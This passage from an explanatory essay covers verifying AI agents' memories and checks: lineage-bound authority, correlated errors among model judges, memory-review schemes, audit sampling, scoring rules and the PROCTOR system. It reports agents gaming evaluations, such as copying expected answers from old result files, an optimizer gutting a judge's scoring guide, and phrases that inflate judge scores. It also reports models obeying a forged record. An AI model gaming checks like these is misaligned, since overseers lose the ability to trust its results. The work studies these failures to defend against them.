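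Such labels follow a general principle called origin-bound authority, under which a note may authorise no more than its original source could, however often the agent summarises, repeats or acts on it. To apply this rule, the system needs a record of the sources and earlier notes that each note came from, known as its lineage.

Let $\Pi(s)$ be the set of actions that source $s$ may authorise. If the agent combines claims from sources $s_1$ and $s_2$ and the new note depends on both, the safe rule is

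$$\Pi(\text{note})=\Pi(s_1)\cap\Pi(s_2)$$

The note may then authorise only what each source could authorise on its own. If the payroll manager says everyone on a list may open the folder, and an outside contractor says Ruiz is on the list, the note "Ruiz may open the folder" cannot authorise access. The manager could have granted it, but the part about Ruiz came from the contractor, who has no authority over the folder. The agent can still use the note as a reason to ask the manager.

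A usable system must record which messages each note depends on. Zhan and colleagues tried a cruder rule that gave every note the lowest authority of any source in the conversation. It cut unauthorised actions to 5.1%, but authorised ones also fell to 5.1%, because nearly every conversation contained some source with little authority. They also point to earlier work that passes on restrictions only from inputs that probably influenced the output. This keeps more notes usable, but the system can drop a necessary restriction if it wrongly guesses that an input had no influence.

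With a correct lineage, the loop can no longer create permission. The log entry "Gave Ruiz payroll access, as previously cleared" descends from the note "Ruiz cleared for payroll," which descends from the contractor's remark. The contractor couldn't authorise access, so the log entry is not valid authorisation, however many times the agent repeats it. Lineage also prevents overcounting of evidence, because five notes with one ancestor count as one source. If somebody finds that the remark was wrong, the company can find every note and register entry that relied on it.

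The software should record the lineage when the agent first reads a message, in a field that the model cannot change. Describing the source in the text of the note is much weaker protection, since the models in *Manufactured Confidence* obeyed a forged official record. Zhan and colleagues assume that attackers cannot change the recorded roles of speakers. If an attacker can change them, or if the software records a pasted email as the user's own words, the label will give the attacker's claim the user's authority.

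Even a perfect lineage doesn't show that a note is true. If the payroll manager did approve Ruiz in May, the note's source and label are correct. But if Ruiz left the project in June and nobody told the agent, the agent will still rely on that note to open the folder in July.

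## What makes a check external

A correct lineage shows the office agent where a note came from, but somebody still has to find out whether Ruiz is on the payroll project today. The agent could check with a copy of itself, a different model, a test program or the payroll manager, but some of these checks are much more useful than others.

An external check is one whose errors do not depend on the errors of the thing checked, and which the checked agent cannot alter. Few checks meet that definition completely, so it helps to ask how independent a check is along five separate lines:

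- **Context:** the checker works without the conversation, plans and notes that led to the answer.
- **Model:** the checker runs on a different language model, or on none.
- **Information:** the checker can see facts that the agent lacked or ignored.
- **Interests:** the checker gains nothing from letting bad work pass.
- **Record:** the agent cannot change the check, its result or the log that stores the result.

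*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a single-author preprint, uses a similar scheme. It also includes context and model, but its other two dimensions are whether the reviewer remembers earlier rounds of review and whether it ranks below the agent it reviews. Interests and control of the record matter more when an agent can gain from a passing result or write to the log.

The table rates seven common checks. The ratings come from reasoning about how each check works, since nobody seems to have measured all five lines together.

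| Check | Context | Model | Information | Interests | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, new session | High | None | Low | Low | Varies |
| Another model of the same family | High | Low | Low | Low | Varies |
| A model of another family | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Varies |
| Tests the agent wrote | None | Low | Medium | None | Low |
| Tests the agent cannot see | High | High | Medium | High | High |
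| Human reviewer | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| The event itself | High | High | High | High | High |

The first three checks rate low on information because a reviewing model usually reads only what somebody passes to it. How they rate on the record depends on who runs them. If the agent starts the review and reports the verdict itself, it can leave out a bad verdict.

Running a test gives the agent new facts, but if the agent writes its own tests, they will share its blind spots. The agent may also be able to edit a test that fails. Hidden tests avoid both problems, although they can't detect errors in behaviour they don't cover.

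A high rating on one line does not make up for a low one on another. The payroll manager doesn't share the agent's blind spots, but if he sees only the agent's summary, "Ruiz cleared for payroll", he may approve a mistake that the original chat message would have revealed. A project leader who needs Ruiz's help may know all the facts and still have a reason to call the access proper.

### A new session or a new model

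Song tested the first two lines, context and model, on 30 Korean programs, tutorials and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them, and each contained five planted errors. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models then reviewed them in several ways. The main score was F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of findings that matched a planted error.

Claude scored 27.1% when it reviewed the work in the original conversation and 28.6% in a new session, a difference that could easily be chance. A second review in the original conversation scored 21.7%, significantly worse than a new session. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) first reported that a new session also beat a single self-review, but Song withdrew that claim after excluding a run with unverifiable records. GPT-5, however, separated its good patches from its bad ones much better in a new conversation,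 so the benefit of a new session varies.

GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 32.3%, but not significantly higher than Claude in a new session. The lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0%, so a different model can be a worse reviewer.

The stronger reason to use a second model is that it finds different errors. In the first run, Claude in a new session found 56 of the 150 errors, and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85, or 56.7%. Two new sessions of Claude together found only 42.7%.

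The two models still missed more of the same errors than chance would predict. Of the 150 errors, Claude missed 94 and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses had been independent, both models would have missed about 54 of the same errors (94 × 86/150), but they both missed 65. Some errors may have been hard for any reviewer to find.

GPT-5.4's skill may also explain part of the gain. Of the 145 errors that could be compared, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 and the mixed pair found 82, which is not a significant difference. A program matched the findings to the planted errors, and Song did not check its matches by hand. The main comparison also used one of the better pairs of runs.

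### What the checker can see

Giving the judge (the model that evaluates the work) the right documents may matter more than replacing the judge. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a preprint by Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), gives an example. A user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain the answer. A judge that was given only the reply found no error in three attempts. When the judge was also given the passages, it identified one that contained a price range per square foot.

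The researchers, who work at the company Hosho, tested three judges whose prices differed at least tenfold. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. All three judges did much better with the source text, scoring between 0.775 and 0.795, than without it, when they scored between 0.565 and 0.587.

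The judges kept 98% of their ability to find errors when they saw only the most relevant 11% of the source. Similarly, in the case of Alice's false clearance, a correct staff directory fixed every decision with the same model.

A judge that lacks the relevant facts can also make work worse. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its answers to tasks with fixed requirements. The answers met 84% of the requirements before revision, but only 70% after feedback from a judge that had not seen the task. Feedback from a judge that saw the user's request but not the requirements lowered the share nearly as much. The revised answers met 87% of the requirements when the model was simply told to revise, and 90% when it received a list of its real mistakes. Most of the numerical predictions from the researchers' theory failed, so these measurements deserve more weight than the theory.

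A reviewer checking the office agent needs the access register, the project schedule and the message the note was based on. A more expensive model that reads only the note cannot detect that Ruiz has left.

### Two judges can make one mistake

Suppose two judges each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If they always miss the same errors, both miss 20%, and the second judge adds nothing. Most real pairs fall somewhere between. Let $q$ be the share of errors that each judge misses, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they coincide. The share that both miss is

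$$q^2+\rho\,q(1-q)$$

Suppose two judges each pass 20% of wrong work and never reject right work. A pass from one judge then multiplies the odds that the work is right by 1/0.2, or 5. If the judges' misses have a correlation of 0.5, both pass 12% of wrong work, so passes from both multiply the odds by about 8. The multiplier would be 25 if the misses were independent and 5 if they coincided.

The preprint *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured the correlation between the errors of three recent models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model chose the better response in each of 400 pairs. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

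The same problem affects larger panels. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, the panel contains roughly as much evidence as this number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

As the panel grows, this number approaches $1/\rho$. With a correlation of 0.39, a panel of any size is worth at most about 2.6 independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models that judged whether one sentence followed from another, and *SynthAVE* (2026) applied it to judges that checked labels for online products.

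| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, smaller open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Kohli, seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading models from three companies | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

Kohli's nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 290 of them (90.9%). Independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong, but these judges were on 29 items. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. The correct answer was defined as the majority view of 100 people, so some of the judges' "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Kohli estimates, however, that difficult items explain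 only a small part of the panel's shortfall on the first set.

Other tests found the same pattern on questions whose answers were less open to debate. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that wrong models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting did not reveal which one.

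### Does a different family help?

Choosing a judge from another model family helps in some settings. *SynthAVE* found an error correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. Kim and colleagues also found more shared errors among models from the same company, but more accurate models shared more errors even when their companies and designs differed. Hossain and colleagues found almost no benefit among leading models, with a correlation of 0.40 between Gemini models and 0.42 between models from different companies.

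The correlation between leading models and smaller open models was only 0.07. Adding five smaller judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second, harder set of questions, the mixed panel did best. Independence is useful only if the judge is also accurate, since a coin toss is independent of every judge but gives no information about the answer.

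Comparing how judges behave may be a better way to choose them. In the preprint *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used file compression to measure how much the patterns in 38 models' texts differed, since texts with similar patterns compress well together. Pairs of models with very different patterns shared fewer wrong answers on ten other tests, even after the researchers controlled for ability and similarity of meaning. The link was modest, so the measure could help identify promising pairs but could not show that a particular pair is independent.

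A more convincing, direct test is for the company to give both judges the same questions with known answers and count how often both get the same one wrong. Hossain and colleagues recommend such a trusted set and used about 100 labelled examples in their own tests. They also warn against treating every vote as separate evidence. In up to 28% of their comparisons, doing so made one system look significantly better than another, but counting each question once did not.

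### What the Dawid and Skene model shows about agreement

When nobody knows the right answers, it is tempting to work out from the votes alone which judges are reliable. Dawid and Skene proposed a method for this in 1979, to estimate the true responses of patients from several recorded answers. As *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) describes it, the method usually runs as follows:

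1. Take the majority answer to each question as a first guess at the truth.
2. Estimate each judge's error rates by comparing its answers with these guesses.
3. Recalculate the probable truth, giving more weight to judges with low error rates.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

The method can find a good judge among poor ones, but votes alone cannot show that the panel as a whole is mostly right. Suppose three judges answer yes-or-no questions independently, each is right with probability $a$, and the true answer is yes in a share $\pi$ of cases. The chance that all three say yes is

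$$P(\text{three yes})=\pi a^3+(1-\pi)(1-a)^3$$

If three judges vote independently on yes-or-no questions, the true answer is yes 80% of the time, and each judge is right 90% of the time, the chance that all three vote yes is 58.3%. The chance is the same if the true answer is yes 20% of the time and each judge is right only 10% of the time. Every other pattern of votes also has the same probability in both cases, so collecting more votes can't show whether the panel is mostly right or mostly wrong.

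The first step of the method assumes that the majority is usually right. *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model* (2019) makes a similar assumption, that most annotators label consistently. The assumption is often reasonable, but it can fail. When agents' memory stores accepted only notes that agreed with the majority of their records, stores that started mostly false became even worse.

A few questions with known answers can replace the assumption that a judge is usually right. If a judge is either right 90% of the time or wrong 90% of the time, five correct answers to five such questions favour the judge being right 90% of the time by 9⁵ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) anchored the method this way with 400 human labels for its two language-model classifiers, but it also started from an assumption that the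 classifiers were fairly accurate.

The method's second weakness is that it assumes judges' errors are independent given the true answer. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the model's key assumption. Suppose that yes and no are equally common, and three judges are each right 80% of the time, but two of them are copies that always give the same answer. The third agrees with the copies in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of cases. Under the independence assumption, the votes fit perfectly with the copies always being right and the third judge being right 68% of the time. The method would then ignore the third judge, the only one that could correct the copies.

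Checking the panel against known answers would expose this mistake, because both copies would get the same fifth of the questions wrong. But better weights cannot add evidence that the panel lacks. In Kohli's tests, the Dawid and Skene method and accuracy-based weights closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even with access to the correct answers. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) shows that the Dawid and Skene method can beat majority voting when most labellers are spammers, but can do worse when its assumptions are wrong.

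Disagreement between judges shows that some of their answers are wrong, even when the correct answers are unknown. If two judges disagree on 30% of yes-or-no questions, at least one is wrong each time, so they cannot both have an accuracy above 85%. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) uses such contradictions to raise an alarm about a panel of judges. It also says that this reasoning cannot show that judges who agree are correct.

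### Execute-Distill-Verify and the self-confirmation trap

*Beyond Self-Reflection*, a 2026 preprint by Zhu, Qi and colleagues, tests a partly independent check on what agents store in memory. The check is meant to prevent what the researchers call the self-confirmation trap, in which an agent makes a mistake, endorses or excuses it when reflecting on the task, and saves it as advice. In their example, the rules forbid customers from paying for reservation changes with travel certificates. An agent tries to use one, and the system rejects the payment. The agent concludes that it took the steps in the wrong order and saves advice to reorder them and try again.

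A stored lesson counts as a trap only if the rules or feedback show that the agent acted wrongly and the lesson recommends or justifies that action. An accurate record of a failure is not a trap. An error that a model introduces when writing the lesson is not a trap either, though it also makes the memory worse.

The researchers' system, Execute-Distill-Verify, divides the work among three models:

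1. **Execute:** two different models each attempt the task twice, without seeing each other's work.
2. **Distill:** a third model compares the four attempts with the rules and the feedback, then proposes lessons.
3. **Verify:** the two models that attempted the task review each lesson separately. The system stores it only if both approve.

Three people then checked stored lessons without knowing which method had produced each one. The lessons came from a set of customer-service tasks for a shop, and every task had at least one failed attempt.

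| Method | How it produces lessons | Lessons that were traps |
|---|---|---|
| Direct self-reflection | One attempt, and the same agent writes and stores lessons | 22% |
| ReasoningBank | One attempt, which a model first judges a success or failure | 16% |
| RB-MaTTS | Four attempts by one model, which the method compares | 11% |
| Execute-Distill-Verify | Separate models attempt and distill, and two must approve | 5% |

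The researchers also measured the review step alone by applying different approval rules to the same proposed lessons.

| Who had to approve | Stored lessons that were correct | Correct lessons kept | Wrong lessons rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Reviewer A | 90.0% | 90.0% | 60.0% |
| Reviewer B | 91.7% | 88.0% | 68.0% |
| Both | 96.5% | 82.0% | 88.0% |

Of every 100 proposed lessons, 80 were correct and 20 were wrong. The two reviewers together kept about 66 of the correct lessons and 2 of the wrong ones. Losing about 14 correct lessons this way is worthwhile if a wrong lesson does much more harm than a missing one.

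The two reviewers missed the same wrong lessons about as often as chance would predict. Reviewer A approved 40% of the wrong lessons and reviewer B approved 32%, so if their errors were independent, both would have approved 12.8%, close to the actual 12%. Approval from both therefore multiplied the odds that a lesson was correct by about 6.8, compared with 2.3 for A alone and 2.8 for B alone. But Zhu and colleagues do not report how many lessons they examined, so this result and the trap rates may be partly due to chance.

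Wrong lessons also changed what agents did. In selected cases where an agent retrieved one, it repeated the mistake in 50% of 60 attempts. Removing the lesson lowered this rate to 30% and raised the share of successful tasks from 40% to 55%. Correcting the lesson instead lowered the rate to 20% and raised the share of successful tasks to 65%.

The review contributed only part of the system's success. An agent with Execute-Distill-Verify memory succeeded on 88.6% of the shop tasks, compared with 87.1% without the review. When one model played all three roles, the success rate was between 86.6% and 87.1%. On tasks the system had not used to build its memory, it averaged 85.1% across three service domains, compared with 81.1% for RB-MaTTS and 76.4% without memory.

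The check is only partly external. The reviewers had attempted the task, so they may approve a lesson that repeats their own mistake. If both models assume that contractors stay on a project until their contracts end, both will approve a lesson saying so. The reviewers also read the same four attempts, use no answer key and do not test the lesson on a new attempt. The review instructions list stored lessons alongside the official rules, so an old mistake may look like a rule.

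The rules and the feedback from tools do bring in some outside information, such as the fact that a payment failed, but a tool can also accept an action that the rules forbid. People measured the 5% trap rate by comparing the lessons with the rules and the record of the task. The two reviewers could not have measured it, because they had approved every lesson in the store.

### Who audits the auditor?

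If an agent cannot certify itself, it seems its auditor cannot either. The auditor then needs a second auditor, who needs a third, and so on without end. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) calls this problem "infinite monitoring chains". If the chain stops at some trusted auditor, that auditor seems to have the authority to certify itself, which the agent did not have.

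The objection fails because a chain of checks can end in an outcome that no participant controls, rather than in another auditor's opinion. Suppose the office agent says that Ruiz has left the payroll project, and an auditing model agrees. At the end of the month, the accounts show whether Ruiz charged any hours to the project. If neither model can write to the accounts, this check can show that both were wrong, and it doesn't require a better reasoner than either model.

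The outcome also has to be one the agent did not cause. If the agent removes Ruiz's access and then notes that Ruiz no longer opens the payroll folder, it has confirmed only that the removal worked.

When real outcomes are slow to appear, a company can test auditors on planted errors. Suppose it confirms 100 notes with the payroll manager, then makes 50 of them false, for example by changing a name. One auditor flags 45 of the false notes and 5 of the true ones, so a pass from this auditor multiplies the odds that a note is true by (45/50)/(5/50), or 9. Another auditor flags 20 of the false notes and 5 of the true ones, so its pass multiplies the odds by only 1.5. The company can compare the two without a better auditor because it already knows which notes are false.

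Tests with planted cases can still overstate how well an auditor performs. In Song's experiment, Claude appears from the logs to have planted the errors in its own documents. It could plant only errors it could think of, so the test probably missed some of its blind spots. Cases should therefore come from people, other models and past mistakes. An auditor may also do well on planted notes but badly on ordinary ones if the two look different.

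Somebody must still read the accounts and keep track of which notes were changed, and they can misread, forget or keep poor records. But misreading the accounts is unlikely to coincide with the agent's mistake about Ruiz, and a second person can look at the same page.

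## How to design audits and outcome feedback for sources and memories

The payroll manager can settle whether Ruiz left the project, but his answer improves later decisions only if the company has recorded who claimed what. The company has to record the claims before anyone knows the answer, because people easily remember a vague warning as a firm prediction once it has come true.

The record can be a ledger, a list that the agent can add to but cannot edit. Before the office agent acts on the message about Ruiz, the software stores an entry like this:

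| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Ruiz had left the payroll project by 3 June |
| Source | Colleague's agent, with its key and current configuration |
| Kind of question | Project departures |
| Stated confidence | 90% |
| Settling event | The staffing list that the payroll manager signs on 30 June |
| Outcome | Pending |

The work then goes as follows:

1. The agent proposes the claim, the confidence and the settling event. The software that delivered the message fills in the source and the time.
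2. The software carries out the agent's action only after it has stored the entry.
3. On 30 June a separate process, running under an account that the agent cannot use, reads the signed list and adds the outcome. If it makes a mistake, somebody adds a correction and the mistake stays visible.
4. The same process recalculates the source's standing on project departures, for example as a beta score. The agent can read the score and the counts behind it but cannot change them.

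The agent could still weaken the ledger by leaving out a claim it relied on or by wording a claim too vaguely to be refuted. An auditor should therefore compare some of the agent's actions with the ledger to find omissions, and the software should reject a vague entry such as "Ruiz may have moved on" until it includes a date and an event that would settle the claim. That event also has to be independent of the source. If the manager copies his staffing list from the schedules that the colleague's agent keeps, the list will contain the same mistakes, so checking against it won't reveal them.

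When the agent relies on a stored note, such as "Ruiz cleared for payroll", it logs the note as the source in the same ledger. Few notes are used often enough to build a track record of their own, so the company should also keep a record for each way of producing notes, such as summarizing project chats. If those summaries are often wrong, the agent should give little weight even to a new one. The best time to check a note is when it is first used, because early corrections do the most good.

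### How many claims to check

The signed list settles claims about departures at almost no cost, but checking most other claims takes somebody's time. Suppose the memory store holds several thousand notes and the company wants to know whether fewer than 5% are wrong. An auditor draws $n$ notes at random and finds no errors. If 5% or more of the notes were wrong, the chance of such a clean sample would be at most $0.95^n$, so the auditor needs

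$$0.95^n\le 0.05,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95}\approx 58.4$$

The auditor therefore has to check 59 notes. If all 59 are right, the company can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, because a store with a higher rate would pass this test less than one time in twenty. At the same confidence level, 20 notes without an error show only that the rate is below about 14%, and showing that it is below 1% requires 299 notes without an error.

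The company has to decide before the audit how many notes to check and how many errors to tolerate. If it tolerates one error, it needs to check 93 notes instead of 59 to reach the same conclusion. An auditor who finds an error and then draws another 59 notes gives a bad store a second chance to pass.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor notices every error. If the auditor catches only 80% of them, 59 clean checks show only that the true error rate is below 6.25%, and the company needs 74 clean checks to show that it is below 5%.

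Random selection matters as much as the number of notes checked. A computer should draw the sample after the agent has stored the notes, so that the agent can't choose or predict which ones the auditor will see. Complaints help the company find errors but are a poor basis for estimating how common errors are. The company should also sample payroll notes separately, because it can't judge their accuracy from 59 correct notes about meeting rooms.

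### Sources the agent has stopped asking

Suppose a new source gets its first two reports wrong, which gives it a beta score of 0.25. If the agent consults only sources that score at least 0.5, it will never consult this one again, and the score will stay at 0.25 even if the source is normally right 95% of the time. An overrated source's score does get corrected, because the agent keeps consulting the source and its errors bring the score down.

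The remedy is to occasionally send low-rated sources randomly chosen questions and log their answers without acting on them. The company then has to correct the sources' accuracy scores for how often it asked. Suppose the office agent handles 1,000 questions about departures in a year and sends all of them to a shared calendar, which is right 780 times. The agent also sends the 100 hardest questions to a staffing database, and the software sends the database a random tenth of the other 900.

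| Questions | Number | Database asked | Database right | Each answer stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 100 | 100 | 60 | 1 question |
| Others | 900 | 90 | 81 | 10 questions |

The database is the better source overall, although it was right on only 141 of the 190 questions it received, or 74%, compared with 78% for the calendar. Hard questions are heavily overrepresented among those 190. Each of the 90 ordinary questions had a one-in-ten chance of going to the database, so its answer should count ten times. The corrected estimate of the database's accuracy is (60 × 1 + 81 × 10)/1,000, or 87%.

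In general, the process divides each result by the probability $\pi_i$ that the software would ask the source that question. With $c_i$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the estimate is

$$\hat a=\frac{\sum_i c_i/\pi_i}{\sum_i 1/\pi_i}$$

The ledger therefore also needs a field for the probability of asking, which the software must record at the time. The correction makes the estimate noisier. One more error among the 90 ordinary questions would lower it by a percentage point, and chance alone could move it by about five points either way. Very small probabilities add more noise, and no weighting can correct for a kind of question that the source never receives.

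Similarly, if the office agent wrongly refuses somebody access, the company finds out only if that person complains. The software can check for such mistakes by sending a random share of the refusals to the payroll manager for a second decision, rather than by granting some requests at random, which would be reckless.

### Late outcomes and questions that never settle

Good and bad outcomes often arrive at different speeds. Suppose a source makes 100 reports on 1 June, 90 right and 10 wrong. Five of the wrong reports cause complaints within a week, and the rest of the outcomes arrive with the signed list on 30 June. On 8 June the ledger contains five errors and no successes, so the source's beta score is 1/7, or 0.14. On 30 June the same source scores 91/102, or 0.89.

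The process should group claims by the date the source made them and score each group when all its outcomes are due. Counting pending claims as right could inflate the source's score. If five early complaints look alarming, the company can suspend the source while it investigates, without changing the score.

Some claims can never be settled, such as a claim that Ruiz would have misused the folder. Suppose a source has made 100 claims, of which 60 were right, 10 were wrong and 30 are unsettled. It has been right on 86% of the settled claims, but its true accuracy could be from 60% to 90%, depending on how many of the other 30 are right. The agent should see how many claims are unsettled, and the source should gain no standing from them. Otherwise a source could protect its score by being vague whenever it is unsure.

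### When advice changes the outcome

Acting on advice can make it look wrong as well as right. Suppose a source warns that a contractor will miss a training deadline, the agent sends a reminder, and the contractor finishes on time. Marking the warning as an error would penalize the source for being useful.

For minor matters, the company can run an experiment to measure a warning's accuracy separately from the effect of acting on it. Suppose the source issues 100 warnings that a contractor will miss a deadline, and the software sends reminders in a random half of the cases. Without a reminder, 40 of 50 contractors miss the deadline, and with one, only 10 of 50 do, which shows that the reminders work. The source's warnings are therefore right 80% of the time when nobody acts on them, although a count over all 100 would give 50%.

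Nobody should withhold a warning about payroll data to measure how accurate the warning is. The company needs to check it against an event that the warning could not have affected. For example, if a signed transfer letter shows that Ruiz left on 1 June, a message sent on 3 June cannot have caused the transfer.

### Which source to blame

A bad decision often rests on several claims. Suppose the agent grants access because one source says a person belongs to a team and another says the whole team has clearance, so both claims must be true. If the first source is right 90% of the time, the second is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, then both are right 54% of the time and at least one is wrong the other 46%. When the decision proves unfounded, the chance that the first source was wrong is 0.10/0.46, or 22%, and the chance that the second was wrong is 0.40/0.46, or 87%.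 These add up to more than 100% because both sources may have been wrong.

It is better to find out which claim was false than to divide the blame between the sources. An equal split would be unfair to the better source. Dividing the blame by these percentages is fairer on average, but a source with a low score then takes most of the blame for failures that nobody has examined, which keeps its score low. The company can check each claim separately because each has its own ledger entry and settling event, and if there are too many failures to investigate, it can examine a random sample. It should also log the agent's conclusion as a separate claim, since both sources may have been right and the agent may have misread them.

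### Scoring stated confidence

So far each outcome has counted as right or wrong, but the ledger also contains the source's stated confidence. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for probability forecasts, takes that confidence into account. If a source gives its claim a probability $p$, and $o$ is 1 when the claim turns out right and 0 when it turns out wrong, the score is $(p-o)^2$. Lower scores are better.

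Compare two sources that are each right on 80 of 100 claims. One gives every claim 80%, and the other gives every claim 99%.

| | Says 80% | Says 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for each right claim | 0.04 | 0.0001 |
| Penalty for each wrong claim | 0.64 | 0.9801 |
| Average Brier score | 0.160 | 0.196 |

The honest source does better, although the boastful one pays almost nothing when it is right. This follows from the squaring. If a source really believes that a claim has probability $q$ but reports $p$, it expects a penalty of

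$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The last term does not depend on the report, so the source does best by setting $p$ equal to $q$. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. The rule would not be proper without the squaring. The average gap between $p$ and $o$ is 0.32 for the honest source and 0.206 for the boastful one, so a company that used this gap as its score would reward sources for exaggerating.

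The Brier score also favours sources that distinguish their strong claims from their weak ones. A source that assigns 95% confidence to half its claims and 65% to the other half, and is right at those rates, also gets 80% right overall, but its score is 0.1375. The agent can still use the boastful source if it reads that source's "99%" as 80%.

Honest reporting is the best strategy only for a source that cares only about its average score. If the company gives all its business to the month's best scorer, a source in second place may gain by gambling on extreme claims. A penalty that cannot exceed 1 won't deter a source that could steal a large sum, so the cap on stakes is still necessary.

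### PROCTOR

A company that builds such a system has to expect the thing it measures to adapt to the measurement. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a single-author preprint, describes this in systems that rewrite an agent's instructions, test the new version and keep it if it scores better. In an early prototype, the agent judged code quality, and the model rewriting its instructions replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The software could no longer read the judge's replies and silently recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything. A constant 3 was closer to the reference scores than the judge's real ratings had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system chose the broken version.

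PROCTOR, the system that Wahi built in response, divides the work among four roles:

- The Orchestrator runs the tests, keeps the records and applies changes. Only this role has tools.
- The Critic reads failed cases and diagnoses the cause.
- The Optimizer drafts a small change to the instructions.
- The Teacher, also a language model, reviews the draft and can reject it.

Each draft first goes through mechanical checks, such as a limit on the number of edits and a scan for commands to read files. The Teacher cannot overrule a rejection by these checks. If the draft passes and the Teacher approves it, the Orchestrator applies it, reruns the tests, and undoes the change if the pass rate falls.

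The Orchestrator also sets some test cases aside before the first change and never shows them to the other roles. On the largest set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 visible cases and 10.5 points on the 19 hidden ones. This is modest evidence that the improvement was general, because 10.5 points is two cases out of 19, and rerunning an unchanged set could move the result by one case. Wahi considers it good evidence. Most of the other sets had fewer than 20 cases, too few for PROCTOR to hide any.

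Another safeguard is to plant an impossible case in each test set, one that an agent can pass only by copying the answer, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. Wahi now does this because of an accident. The answer key for one of 47 contract cases wrongly listed an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation. No honest reader would report that, yet some runs scored 47 out of 47 because the agents had found old result files and copied the expected answers. Without tools or old files, the same system scored 68.1%. The company could put a random contractor number in the answer file for one question and nowhere else. This catches careless cheating, but an agent that recognised the impossible case could fail it on purpose.

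Another faulty answer did more damage. The software that turned reviewers' comments into answer labels marked a contract as compliant if it didn't find a certain piece of text, so it mislabeled a contract that lacked its required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge followed the label and marked the agent wrong, and the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions. Rerunning the tests could not expose the mistake, because the deletion raised the score against the same false label. The outcomes in the company's ledger can be wrong in the same way, so an auditor should compare a random sample of them with the original documents.

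Wahi counts 13 rejections and reversals by PROCTOR's automatic checks over about fifty rounds of changes. In six of these cases, the Teacher model had read and approved a draft change, but measuring the result showed that it made performance worse. One such change reduced a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The 13 include the placeholder incident, but Wahi writes elsewhere that only a human audit caught it, so the true number of automatic catches may be 12.

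PROCTOR leaves several problems unsolved. Three of the eleven kinds of failure that Wahi lists have no mechanical remedy. One is a judge with the wrong priorities, such as the one that failed an agent for reporting an illegal three-year contract term instead of a stray semicolon. The Optimizer also gets three attempts at each change and remembers the Teacher's objections, so it may learn to get changes approved instead of improving the agent. Similarly, with another judge, adding phrases that it tended to reward to the agent's explanations raised their pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% but made the agent no better at finding defects.

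Improving the judge is difficult. Rewriting the code judge's guide four times did not help. Making the judge give its reasons before its score raised exact agreement with the reference scores from 42.6% to 51.9%, but a model had produced 39 of the 54 reference scores. Wahi used a single family of models and reports no comparison with a system without these safeguards, so the preprint is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how well PROCTOR works.

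### AI note writers on X

Community Notes, on the social network X, is a large example of standing that depends on outside ratings. Volunteers propose short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note publicly only if enough contributors with different points of view rate it helpful. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting language models write notes too, while leaving all the rating to people. X admitted the first AI note writer in September 2025.

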